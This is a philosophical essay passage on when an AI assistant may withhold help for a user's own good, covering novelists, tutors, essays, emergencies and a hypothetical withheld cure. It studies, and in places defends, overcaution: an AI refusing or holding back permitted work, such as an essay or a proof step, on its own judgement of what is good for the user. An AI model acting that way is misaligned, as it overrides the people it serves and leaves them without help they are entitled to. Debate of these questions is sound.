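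A defender of the AI could reply that it owes the novelist nothing. If it declines to help, she is as free as she would have been if nobody had built it, so it hasn't interfered with her.

This is a good reply to someone who accepts Dworkin's account, but it doesn't answer the other two accounts. The friend who came without the wine didn't owe you any either. You resent his reason, and he would have avoided the problem by saying he didn't want to carry it. The reply does show that the novelist has no right to the scene. She can complain about how the AI reached its decision, but not that it took something from her.

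The complaint is fairly minor if she can get the scene from someone else. Suppose there are ten AIs and each independently has an even chance of refusing her. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. With a single AI, it is one in two, and the same is true with ten copies of that AI, because they will all reach the same conclusion. As with the rival AIs discussed earlier, having many helpers protects her only if they sometimes disagree.

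When there is only one helper, its opinion works almost like a law. A chemist who won't sell sleeping pills because he thinks people should learn to relax is a nuisance if the town has four other chemists. If he is the only one for two hundred miles, he has decided that nobody in the town will take them, even if he never meant to have that power.

The AI may also be the only helper left because it drove out the others. Before it arrived, the novelist could have hired an editor to rewrite her scene. If the AI did this work so well that editors found other jobs, its refusal leaves her less free than she would be if nobody had built it. A follower of Dworkin could then reasonably count the refusal as interference, since the AI is withholding help she would otherwise have had. The AI could limit its power over her by explaining why it refused and letting her overrule it, though she might then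 learn less about writing dialogue.

### Consent given in advance

A student asks an AI to tutor her in algebra. On Monday she tells it to give her hints and never answers, even if she begs. On Thursday night she is stuck and begs for the answer. If the AI refuses, it withholds help for her own good and against her present wishes, but it seems to treat her with respect.

All three accounts can explain why. She has consented to the refusal. She decided that hints are better for her, so the AI has not substituted its judgement for hers. And it needn't think badly of her self-control, since it is only acting on what she told it. Odysseus did much the same when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while they sailed past the Sirens.

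His case is unusually easy because he foresaw exactly what he would say and why. The student may have foreseen the frustration of a hard problem, but not that her teacher would move the exam to Friday morning. If that is why she wants the answer, Monday's instruction no longer settles whether the AI should withhold it. The AI can ask her whether something has changed or the problem is just hard, to check whether her instruction was meant to cover this situation. This check will become less reliable if she is clever, because she will soon learn which reply gets her the answer.

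She also needs to be able to withdraw her consent. Otherwise, the AI would be enforcing a decision that she might have good reason to regret. As with the novelist's instruction about her ending, a delay before she can cancel is a sensible compromise, and a day would probably be enough for algebra. People can ask for a longer delay for something more dangerous, but the longer it is, the longer they are bound by a decision they may no longer agree with.

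Consent must also be reasonably specific. Someone who says "Don't give me answers to algebra problems" has told the AI what to refuse. But "Do whatever is best for me" could cover secret help, unasked advice and refusals of almost anything. A person who says this has agreed to let the AI run part of her life, but she has not chosen each later intervention.

### What developers and researchers prescribe

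*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how far Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to look beyond what a user asks for to what is good for her. It says Claude should respect her right to make decisions about her own life. If a programmer wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object, but it should then try to fix the bug her way. Claude should also care about a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest."

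The two aims conflict when someone relies heavily on Claude. Anthropic accepts any reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic makes an exception if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

The first exception follows what the person says, as the algebra tutor does. The second is open to Shiffrin's objection because it relies on Claude's view of what is good for her. What she "would endorse on reflection" is Claude's prediction, not her consent. To limit this danger, Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic also regards too much caution as harmful, so Claude can't treat a refusal as the safe choice.

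OpenAI treats an assistant as a tool. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave, it aims to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool, as far as is safe and feasible. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI said it preferred to make most instructions easy to override so as to "avoid being paternalistic". For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI updated the rules again on 18 August 2026. The main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits, not the aim of maximising autonomy.

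The pirate example is harmless, but implicit overrides also require the AI to infer what someone wants. OpenAI lets its models infer this from context, background knowledge and the user's history. If a user has spent a month asking for hints, the model might reasonably infer that she still wants hints. Unlike Anthropic's second exception, OpenAI's rule depends on what she prefers, not on whether the preference is good for her.

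In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They recognise that this could become paternalistic if an AI nudged everyone towards its own hidden views about the good life. To avoid this, they propose that users and communities decide what the system aims at. Some people may want an AI that simply follows instructions, and others one that promotes their long-term development. They call this approach "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets a person's higher goals for her.

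Giving users and their communities a say in what counts as flourishing guards well against a developer who wants to impose his own idea of a good life. It is less helpful when a user disagrees with her own community. A religious school might want an AI that encourages prayer while a pupil there might not, and giving both a say doesn't settle whom the AI should follow.

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes making conversational AI a fiduciary, with a duty to act in another person's best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. Much of this duty is about loyalty. For instance, if lenders had funded the company behind an AI, the AI would have to disclose this when recommending a loan. A benevolent AI would have no such conflict, but it would still have to decide when a person's best interests justified refusing to help her.

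Erickson would have the AI refuse to give advice on self-harm, but it could answer a question about vaping and warn the user of the risks. He suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects other people, but he offers no rule for combining these factors. He wants the AI to be an adviser and not a moral authority. However, his examples of fiduciaries include both parents and lawyers, who have very different powers. A parent can refuse a child sweets for her own good, whereas a lawyer who thinks his adult client should settle a case can only try to persuade her. Respect for autonomy requires an AI to treat adults as the lawyer treats his client.

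Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask developers to offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would have to opt in, and could then choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The AI would have to briefly justify any pushback with evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule the AI or switch modes.

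The coach could also respond to habits that appear only across many requests. If someone had begun to depend on it for ordinary decisions, it might point this out and ask whether they wanted a different mode. Anderson and colleagues admit that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels still steer people. If a developer made the coach button large and green and hid the concierge in a menu, most users would pick the coach because of the layout.

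They also want developers to follow up after days or weeks and measure things such as regret and progress towards goals. This would catch harm that a thumbs-up at the end of a chat misses, but it wouldn't measure whether the AI had been paternalistic. If the novelist thanked the AI a month later for refusing to write her scene, that would show the refusal had worked out well, but the AI might still have made a decision that was hers to make.

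### The student's essay

A twenty-year-old history student has an essay on the causes of the First World War due tomorrow, and she asks an AI to write all of it. The table shows what each proposal would probably have the AI do, first if she has never mentioned wanting to learn, and then if she told it last week that she wanted to become a better writer.

| Proposal | She has said nothing about learning | She has said she wants to write better |
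|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ask what the essay is for if that is unclear, and otherwise write it | Help her write her own |
| OpenAI | Write it | Probably still write it, since she can change her instructions |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Follow the kind of guidance she has chosen | Guide her, if she has authorised it to |
| Erickson | Warn her of the risks, then probably write it | Question the request, but leave the decision to her |
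| Anderson and colleagues | Write it, unless she has chosen the coach | As the coach, challenge her and let her overrule it |

The proposals differ most over a student who asks for an essay without saying why. Anthropic's rule leaves room for argument here because essays, unlike much code, are usually assigned for practice. Claude might therefore infer that a finished essay isn't in her interest. But she may be studying history only because her engineering degree requires one course in it. Her request doesn't show which is the case, and asking her would settle it faster than trying to infer it.

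Anderson and colleagues also leave the case of a student's essay uncertain. They think an AI can reasonably aim to satisfy immediate preferences in summarising, coding and many other productivity tasks, and they want the well-being mode mainly for personal advice, self-improvement and hard decisions. An essay could belong to either group, and if developers treat it as a productivity task, the AI will write it. The students who most need coaching may also be the least likely to choose it.

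Refusing her for the sake of her education assumes that the refusal would help her learn. Hints did less harm than answers in the mathematics trials described earlier, but people learned to write better letters by reading a finished one. She might learn a lot from a finished essay about the Second World War if she then wrote her own about the First. An AI could offer her this option and leave her free to decline it.

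The AI has a better reason to refuse if she plans to hand the essay in as her own work and her university forbids this. It would then be helping her deceive her examiner and gain an unfair advantage over other students. Refusing for the sake of the examiner and the other students is not paternalistic on any of the three accounts. Erickson would let an AI refuse highly unethical requests, though it is debatable whether one dishonest essay is serious enough. The AI should tell her why it is refusing, so that she doesn't mistake the refusal for a judgement about what is good for her.

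Her university might also make the decision for her by running its own tutoring service built on Claude and telling Claude never to write a whole essay. Anthropic lets organisations that build on Claude restrict what it does for their users. A student who chose the course knowing about this rule has consented to it in advance, but only weakly. Her consent is weaker still if every university has the same rule, since she could not have avoided it by studying elsewhere.

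Less of a fifteen-year-old's education is hers to decide than an adult's, so on Shiffrin's account, an adult who makes her write her own essay takes less out of her control. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, citing teenagers' different developmental needs. An AI tutor could reasonably refuse to write her essay even if she had never asked to be taught. But it would have to give her more of a say as she grew older, or she would reach twenty without having practised deciding when to ask for help.

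## Telling crucial help from convenient help

An AI that withholds help for people's own good may treat them like children, but one that does everything for them may leave them with little to do. A possible compromise is for the AI to give crucial help freely but hold back help that is merely convenient, or wait until someone asks for it. For example, it would immediately rescue a drowning man but wouldn't write someone's novel unless asked.

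Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, suggests something close to this in *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* People often tell him that a life without problems would be terrible, and he agrees. He thinks an AI could destroy the value of the future by solving everyone's problems so aggressively that it took the joy and meaning out of life. He guesses that a good future would leave people with real decisions that had consequences, including the chance to make a mess of things, but would end senseless death and stop brief lapses of judgement from causing horrific, irreversible harm. A driver who glanced at her phone for two seconds might still have to pay for a new bumper, but she wouldn't kill a cyclist.

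In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky gives a reason to treat rescue as a special case. He writes that when people need rescuing, you do it as fast as possible, "and then you're done." Their safety is what matters, so a slower rescue wouldn't be better just because it challenged the rescuer more. But someone who wants to write a novel usually wants to do the writing as well as have the book.

Neither offers a test for telling the two kinds of goal apart. Soares doubts that anyone can yet write down everything people care about, and hopes that a future AI could learn to care about it too. An AI that followed the compromise would still need a way to decide which help was crucial.

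### Need and urgency

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than the food, but other people still have more reason to feed him than to help him build it. Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it uses only their own preferences, and objective otherwise. He argues that subjective standards conflict strongly with our intuitions about which claims are urgent, and that we seem to use objective ones. But he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular, since we may say that food is urgent because people need it, and then that they need it because it is urgent.

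One way out of the circle is to define need independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes several attempts. Harry Frankfurt asks whether a person could stop wanting the thing. A stamp collector who needs one more stamp to complete a set could give up collecting. An addict can't simply stop wanting a drug, and a sick man needs medicine whether he wants it or not. Frankfurt argues that going without harms the addict and the sick man but not the collector, so only the needs of the first two have special moral force.

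David Wiggins judges a need by how bad the harm would be if it went unmet, and by whether anything could change the need or meet it in another way. A diabetic's need for insulin is vital in his sense, because she would die without it, can't adapt to doing without it, and has no substitute for it. A commuter's need for a car is not vital if there is a bus. Wiggins also separates how bad a harm is from how urgently someone must act to prevent it. This distinction is useful for an AI, because a slow-growing tumour may be as deadly as a severed artery but leaves time to ask the patient what she wants.

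The novelist might say that she needs an ending by Friday. She needs it only to meet her deadline, and she could ask for an extension. But perhaps she can't stop wanting to write, any more than the addict can stop wanting the drug. Frankfurt's test would then count writing as a need with moral force. Even so, it wouldn't follow that the AI should write the ending, because she needs to write it herself.

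Need is also connected to whether help is decisive. Colton (2023) argues in *To Have a Need* that a person needs something if the expected quality of her life depends on it counterfactually in a certain way. A child with meningitis needs a diagnosis, but she doesn't need it from the AI if a nearby paediatrician would have made it within the hour. An AI deciding whom to help first could reasonably begin with people who have nobody else to help them.

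Needs don't always come before wants. In his 1984 essay *Necessity and desire*, Frankfurt warns that it often makes sense for a person to give up something she needs badly for something she only wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar example from James Griffin, in which a group of scholars prefer a library extension to exercise equipment. They need exercise for their health and only want the books, but it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment. People's needs are therefore a good guide to what help the AI should have ready, but the fact that they need something is a poor reason to make them accept it.

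### Losing the power to choose again

Soares's concern about irreversible consequences suggests another criterion, that help is crucial when it prevents a person from losing the ability to make further choices. By this criterion, stopping a woman from walking under a lorry is crucial, but stopping her from putting a year's savings into a failing café is not, because she can learn from that mistake and try something else. This lets people take responsibility for their mistakes while protecting their ability to do so.

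Crucial help can't include preventing every irreversible loss of options, or the AI would be like the copilot that kept its spacecraft hovering instead of landing. The AI should protect people's general ability to live and choose, which they usually keep when they give up one particular option.

Even with this correction, the criterion leaves out some crucial help. A kidney stone can cause agony for days and then pass, leaving the patient as free as before. Most people would call pain relief crucial, though her future choices don't depend on it. The criterion also doesn't settle what the AI should do when someone knowingly risks her life. A climber who has thought carefully about the danger isn't having a brief lapse of judgement. If the AI stops her from climbing in order to preserve her future choices, it overrides one of the choices that matter most to her now.

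### The result or the doing

Danaher asks whether people value a task for its result or for the act of doing it. When friends divide a restaurant bill, they want the right figures, so nobody loses anything if a phone does the sum. A text saying that someone has arrived safely is useful whoever writes it. But "I love you" may be valuable because the person saying it is thinking of you at that moment, and an app that sends it on schedule can't supply that.

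Many tasks have both kinds of value. A message of affection can matter partly because it is sincere and partly because it cheers someone up. Danaher suggests that people do such tasks themselves at least some of the time. He recommends avoiding AI help altogether when the task is valuable in itself, relying on help is likely to weaken a wide range of a person's abilities, and the practical benefit is slight. He thinks whether a task is valuable in itself depends partly on what the individual finds rewarding and partly on social norms. A best man who finds writing dull might be happy to let an AI write his speech, but the groom may expect him to have written it.

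This criterion identifies whether help would take anything away from the person being helped besides the work, not whether the help is crucial. Bathing an elderly mother is important for her health, and her son may also value doing it himself. If help would take away only the work, the AI has little reason to hold back, even when the help is trivial. The original proposal was therefore too strict, because it would have the AI wait before dividing a restaurant bill.

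### Capabilities and life plans

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a more formal account. They build on the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they can do and be, not just by what they own. Their model starts with Q, the set of all the ways of living open to a person. Two other sets then pick out what matters most:

- Q* contains the ways of living in Q that keep her above a minimum level of every central capability. They use Martha Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play.
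- M contains the ways of living in Q that are best by her own considered values. A way of living belongs in M if no alternative in Q is at least as good for all her goals and better for one.

In symbols, with b for a way of living, r(b) for the capabilities it gives her, θ for the minimum levels and v(b) for how well it serves each of her goals:

Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ}

M = {b in Q : no b′ in Q has v(b′) > v(b)}

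Help is "meaningful" if it improves either set. An improvement gives her something at least as good as each option she had before, and something better than at least one of them. Help that improves Q only as judged by her passing preferences is a "weak" benefit. London and Heidari give the example of a smart speaker that lets someone play music without picking up a phone. For many users, this does nothing for their larger plans.

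Suppose the novelist cares about two things, writing her own books and spending time with her child, and rates each way of living out of ten.

| Way of living | Her own writing | Time with her child |
|---|---|---|
| Writes every evening | 8 | 4 |
| Gives up writing | 0 | 9 |
| Writes late at night, exhausted | 5 | 3 |

Writing late at night is worse on both counts than writing every evening, so it isn't in M. The other two options are in M because neither is better than the other on both counts, and the choice between them is up to her. London and Heidari don't add the scores together, since she may have no fixed rate for trading writing against time with her child.

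If the AI takes over her shopping and paperwork, writing every evening might score 8 for her own writing and 6 for time with her child. This improves one of her best options and makes nothing worse for her, so the help is meaningful. If the AI offers to write the novel instead, accepting scores 0 and 9, the same as giving up. By her considered values, the offer adds nothing. It is at most a weak benefit, because she might enjoy seeing the book in a shop window.

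These definitions help with cases that are neither crucial nor merely convenient, such as a novel the woman could never finish alone. Finishing it may be one of her main goals, and an AI that taught her to structure a plot could advance that goal without securing any basic capability. The definitions also explain why chores can deserve more help than a masterpiece. Doing someone's paperwork can give her an evening for what she cares about.

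The model is limited because it compares the options a person has before she chooses, so an extra option can look harmless even if it will tempt her every day for two years. It also assumes her values are fixed, so it doesn't settle what the AI should do if its help gradually changes them.

### High stakes and decisive help

Crucial help need not be decisive, and decisive help need not be crucial, so there are four kinds of case.

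| | Decisive | Dispensable |
|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | The AI finds a woman under a collapsed building where nobody else would have looked | The AI reminds a man to take his heart tablets, as his wife does every morning |
| **Low stakes** | The AI tells the retired postman the key step in his domino proof | The AI divides a restaurant bill |

The criteria agree about the woman under the building but give different advice elsewhere.

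| Case | Need and urgency | Keeping the power to choose | Result or doing | Capabilities and life plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed building | Help at once | Help at once | Help, since only the result matters | Help, since her basic capabilities are at risk |
| Heart tablets | Help if his wife might forget | Help as a precaution | Help, but his wife may value reminding him | Help if it makes him safer |
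| Domino proof | Wait to be asked | Wait to be asked | Hold back, since he values the search | Hold back if solving it himself is one of his goals |
| Restaurant bill | No need to help | No need to help | Help, since only the result matters | A weak benefit at most |

The example of the heart tablets shows that high-stakes help can be almost useless when someone else already gives it. If the wife forgets one morning in a hundred, and the AI independently forgets one in a thousand, then with both trying to remind him he will go without a reminder one morning in 100,000. The AI can provide most of this benefit without taking over from her, for instance by reminding him at noon if he still hasn't taken the tablets.

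In low-stakes cases, the result-or-doing criterion is the most useful. Neither the proof nor the bill matters much in practice, and the other criteria don't explain very well why the AI should be so much more careful about the proof. It should be more careful because the postman has spent three weeks looking for the key step and wants to be the one who finds it, while nobody at the restaurant minds who works out the bill.

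### Whether researchers can ask patients to wait

Many of the greatest achievements also come from solving crucial problems. Danaher and Nyholm count the value of the output towards the size of an achievement, and few outputs are as valuable as a cure for a deadly disease. An AI that freely gave all crucial help would therefore take away some of people's best opportunities for achievement.

A hypothetical disease kills 100,000 people a year. Researchers would find a cure in ten years, and an AI could supply the same cure today. If the AI leaves the problem to the researchers, and the death rate stays the same, a million people will die before the cure arrives. If the AI delayed the cure by even one day so that the researchers could check the last step and announce the cure themselves, about 274 people would die.

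Readers of Soares's post had little sympathy for the researchers. One wrote that no sane person would refuse to press a button that ended cancer forever. Another thought the world could manage if a handful of scientists missed out on a Nobel Prize.

It is less obvious why the researchers' interest in achieving the cure should give way. Perhaps it counts for something, but the patients' interest in living outweighs it. Suppose there are 10,000 researchers, and missing the achievement is as bad for each of them as losing five years of life. On that generous assumption, their combined loss is equivalent to 50,000 years of life. If each of the million patients who die waiting would otherwise have lived another 20 years, the patients lose 20 million years, which is 400 times as much.

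This reasoning gives the wrong answer for a rarer disease. If the disease killed only 100 people a year, waiting would cause 1,000 deaths, or 20,000 lost years of life. The researchers' 50,000 years would then outweigh the patients' 20,000, so by this reasoning the AI should let 1,000 people die so that the researchers could have the satisfaction of saving all later patients. Valuing the achievement at one year instead of five would avoid this result here, but the same problem would arise for a disease that killed fewer than 50 people a year.

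It seems better to say that the researchers' interest can't count against the patients' lives at all. Part of the reason is that curing the disease is a great achievement largely because patients need the cure. A researcher who wanted patients to keep dying until he found the cure himself would be using their need to advance his career. Few real researchers want this, and most would be delighted if somebody else found the cure, though a little sorry not to have found it themselves.

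The answer changes when patients have much less to lose. If the disease gave 100,000 people a year hiccups for an afternoon, and they agreed to wait, leaving the cure to the researchers would not be terrible. It is hard to say exactly how mild a disease must be before an interest in achievement starts to count. Severe migraines are probably too serious, because it would be cruel to leave someone in that much pain so that a stranger could work on an interesting problem.

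Some arguments for waiting appeal to patients' own interests, and these do count. If finding the cure themselves would teach researchers how to stop a later epidemic that the AI could not stop, waiting might save more people than would die in the meantime. But a competent AI could usually supply the cure now and teach the researchers afterwards, so this is a weak reason to let a million people die.

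The AI might still leave the researchers something to achieve. It could give them a drug that works and let them find out why. That would be a hard and worthwhile problem, and no patient would have to wait for the drug. But if the explanation would also help cure other diseases, the AI would have to share it.

The loss is still real. The reader who wrote about the cancer button also suspected that a problem can be much more absorbing when civilisation depends on it than when it is a trivial puzzle, and suggested simulations in which people could experience the search for a cure without any real patients. Another proposal was for the AI to act like a game designer and find out how difficult each person wanted her goals to be. People might enjoy such challenges, but they wouldn't give the researchers back the chance to save people.

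The chance to cure a disease ends once anyone cures it. If researchers would have cured this one in ten years, an AI that cures it now ends that chance ten years early. That matters a great deal to the people working on it now but hardly at all to their grandchildren, who could not have cured it either way. Humanity loses more if the AI solves every crucial problem at once, because later generations would then have no diseases left to cure. But each group of patients could still reasonably refuse to die to preserve that opportunity for others.

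### Conveniences that add up

A person may have good reason to mind hundreds of conveniences even if they have no reason to mind any single one. Suppose an AI takes over 30 small jobs a day, each of which used to take six minutes. It chooses dinner, answers the neighbours, picks a birthday card and plans the walk to the station. That saves three hours a day, or 1,095 hours a year. But those hours were also a large share of the time the person spent making small decisions and having ordinary dealings with other people.

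Danaher presents this as a disagreement between the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead and the technology writer Nicholas Carr. Whitehead claimed in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He compared thought to cavalry charges, which an army should save for decisive moments. Carr replies that people who get used to automation may lose the ability to think hard when decisive moments come.

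Danaher thinks neither side is right in every case. He recommends asking how common a task is in a person's life and whether she would need to do it alone if the help failed. Budgeting takes up little of his life and nobody relies on him for it, so he is content to get worse at it. A person who handed over every conversation with her neighbours would give up something that takes up much more of her life.

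Small conveniences can also add up to a large benefit, even when none of them is crucial alone. Danaher cites research suggesting that people short of money or time focus so much on the shortage that they have less attention for anything else. A single mother with two jobs might be able to look for a better one if an AI dealt with her forms and appointments.

The AI should therefore consider all the help it has given a person as well as each request. What the help replaces and what she does with the time it saves matter most. She may lose nothing by handing over thirty jobs she found tedious, but handing over three that brought her into contact with friends could be a serious loss. She may not notice such a loss, so the AI could show her every few months what it has taken over and ask whether she wants any of it back.

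### Different people, different needs

The same help can be convenient for one person and crucial for another, so an AI can't tell which it is from the task alone. A voice-controlled speaker saves most people a few steps across the room, but for someone who can't use her hands, it may be the only way to call a friend or turn on the heating without waiting for a carer.

London and Heidari's model explains this well. They write the way of living that a person achieves as:

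b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is her resources, s is the conditions of her society and c is her characteristics, such as eyesight, strength or the ability to read. The function f is the way she uses those resources. A two-storey house that is a safe home for someone with strong legs may not be safe for her thirty years later, because c has changed.

Society can also determine whether help is crucial or convenient. A lift to the library is a small favour in a city with good buses but matters much more in a village without any. An AI can respond by changing any of the three inputs. It might bring the villager books, teach her to drive or help the council run a bus. A bus would also help her neighbours, and she wouldn't have to ask for a lift each time.

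The minimum levels of capability also depend on c in this model. London and Heidari allow for this because a person with a profound disability might be unable to reach the usual minimum for a capability such as control over her environment, whatever help she received. That reason would apply less often with a very capable AI. If the AI could give her that control, keeping a lower minimum for her would excuse it from providing help she could now use.

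But people with disabilities don't necessarily want more done for them. A blind man may value finding his own way through an unfamiliar city as much as the postman values finding his own proof. The AI needs to make help available and let him decide how much to use.

The AI also shouldn't make people prove they need help. If it reserved its speakers for people who couldn't use their hands, a user would have to disclose a disability to get one, and people with less visible conditions would have to argue their case. Giving a speaker to anyone who asks avoids this. When helping someone burdens others very little, waiting to be asked is a better rule than checking whether the person really needs the help.

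### Needs that grow

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people once thought of refrigeration, central heating and internet access as luxuries but now widely regard them as needs. If this continues, an AI that makes everyone richer could keep turning conveniences into needs until almost everything counted as crucial help and the AI had to provide it.

One reply is to separate a need from whatever satisfies it. People have always needed to keep in touch, and they have used letters, telephones and the internet to do so, but the need may not have grown much. David Miller distinguishes basic needs, which people must meet to live decently in any society, from societal needs, which depend on where they live. Food is a basic need, while reading is a societal need in a technologically advanced country. A man who can't read there suffers a real harm, even though he might have lived well in a village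 a thousand years ago.

Miller's distinction explains why some needs grow, but it doesn't stop them from growing. Central heating began as a comfort in houses that also had fireplaces. Once builders stopped putting in chimneys, the need for central heating became, in Wiggins's terms, entrenched and hard to meet in any other way. An AI's help could become necessary in the same way if employers and schools came to assume that everyone used it.

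London and Heidari make a related point about individuals. When someone comes to rely on an AI for a task essential to her life, that reliance exposes her to serious harm from any fault in the AI. A man who lets an AI manage his medicines for convenience may forget the doses after a few years, and then he can't safely do without it.

The AI could slow this process by keeping other ways of doing things available, as a builder might keep the chimneys. Shops could still take orders from people who don't use the AI, and the man could keep a written list of his medicines. Maintaining alternatives takes resources, and there is no point in keeping one that nobody would ever want. It is most worthwhile where people might later want to do the task themselves.

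Some growth in needs is welcome. People tend to accept most deaths at 90 when medicine can't prevent them, but once an AI could, letting someone die at 90 against her will would look like neglect. Critics worry that such medical needs are a "bottomless pit", since there will always be another treatment to pay for. That worry is less serious if an AI can supply treatments cheaply. It is more serious for an income floor, because if the floor rises with every new luxury, more and more people will end up with the same amount however hard they work. A low floor was supposed to let people's choices affect how much they have.

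### Who should draw the line

The AI may know more than anyone else about what people need. *Knowledge of Need* (McLeod, 2011) argues against the view that people can know their own needs just by feeling them. A man with dangerously high blood pressure needs treatment but may feel perfectly well, so the AI should at least tell him without waiting for him to ask.

Telling him is very different from treating him without his agreement. London and Heidari describe two friends talking on an underground platform. One absent-mindedly boards a train going the wrong way, and the other pulls him off. They think this is justified because the friend knows where he wants to go, he has overlooked a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm is a minor intrusion compared with taking the wrong train. These are sensible conditions for giving crucial help that nobody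 has asked for. The case of the man with high blood pressure doesn't meet them, because there is plenty of time to explain.

An AI that drew the line by itself could be paternalistic, because it would also decide when to withhold help it considered merely convenient. It might judge that the novelist could manage her own paperwork, even though the paperwork was keeping her from writing. She knows better than the AI which tasks she would miss and which she hates, and some of that depends on choices she hasn't made yet. So it makes sense for her to decide what help she gets with her own life.

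A person's preferences shouldn't determine how much help she gets at other people's expense. A man may want to build a monument more than anything, but if the AI can either carry his stones or deliver food to a starving family, it should deliver the food. Where help is scarce, people need a shared standard of urgency, even if Scanlon is right that the case for such a standard is incomplete. An AI with plenty of time for everyone would face this conflict less often, though land and materials would still be limited.

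A public rule could supply the standard. It would let people know in advance what the AI would do without being asked, and it would treat them alike. But it is hard to make such a rule specific enough. The philosopher Kate Soper observes in *A Theory of Human Need* that a theory of universal needs gives less offence if it keeps to very general goals, but is then less able to guide policy. Everyone can agree that people need health, for example, but they may disagree about whether an AI should wake someone at three in the morning because her heartbeat is slightly irregular.

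The best arrangement is probably a short public list of emergencies, such as drowning, fire and sudden illness, in which the AI steps in without asking. The people likely to need the help should have a say in the list, as several philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey recommend for policies about need. For everything else, the AI would tell people what it could do and let each of them decide how much help they wanted. The postman could tell it never to mention dominoes, and someone with a disability could ask for daily help that others rarely want.

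People could also make exceptions to the emergency list. A climber might ask the AI not to rescue her, provided she had thought about it beforehand and could change her mind. But an exception should cover only risks to the person who makes it, so a mother couldn't refuse a diagnosis for her feverish child.
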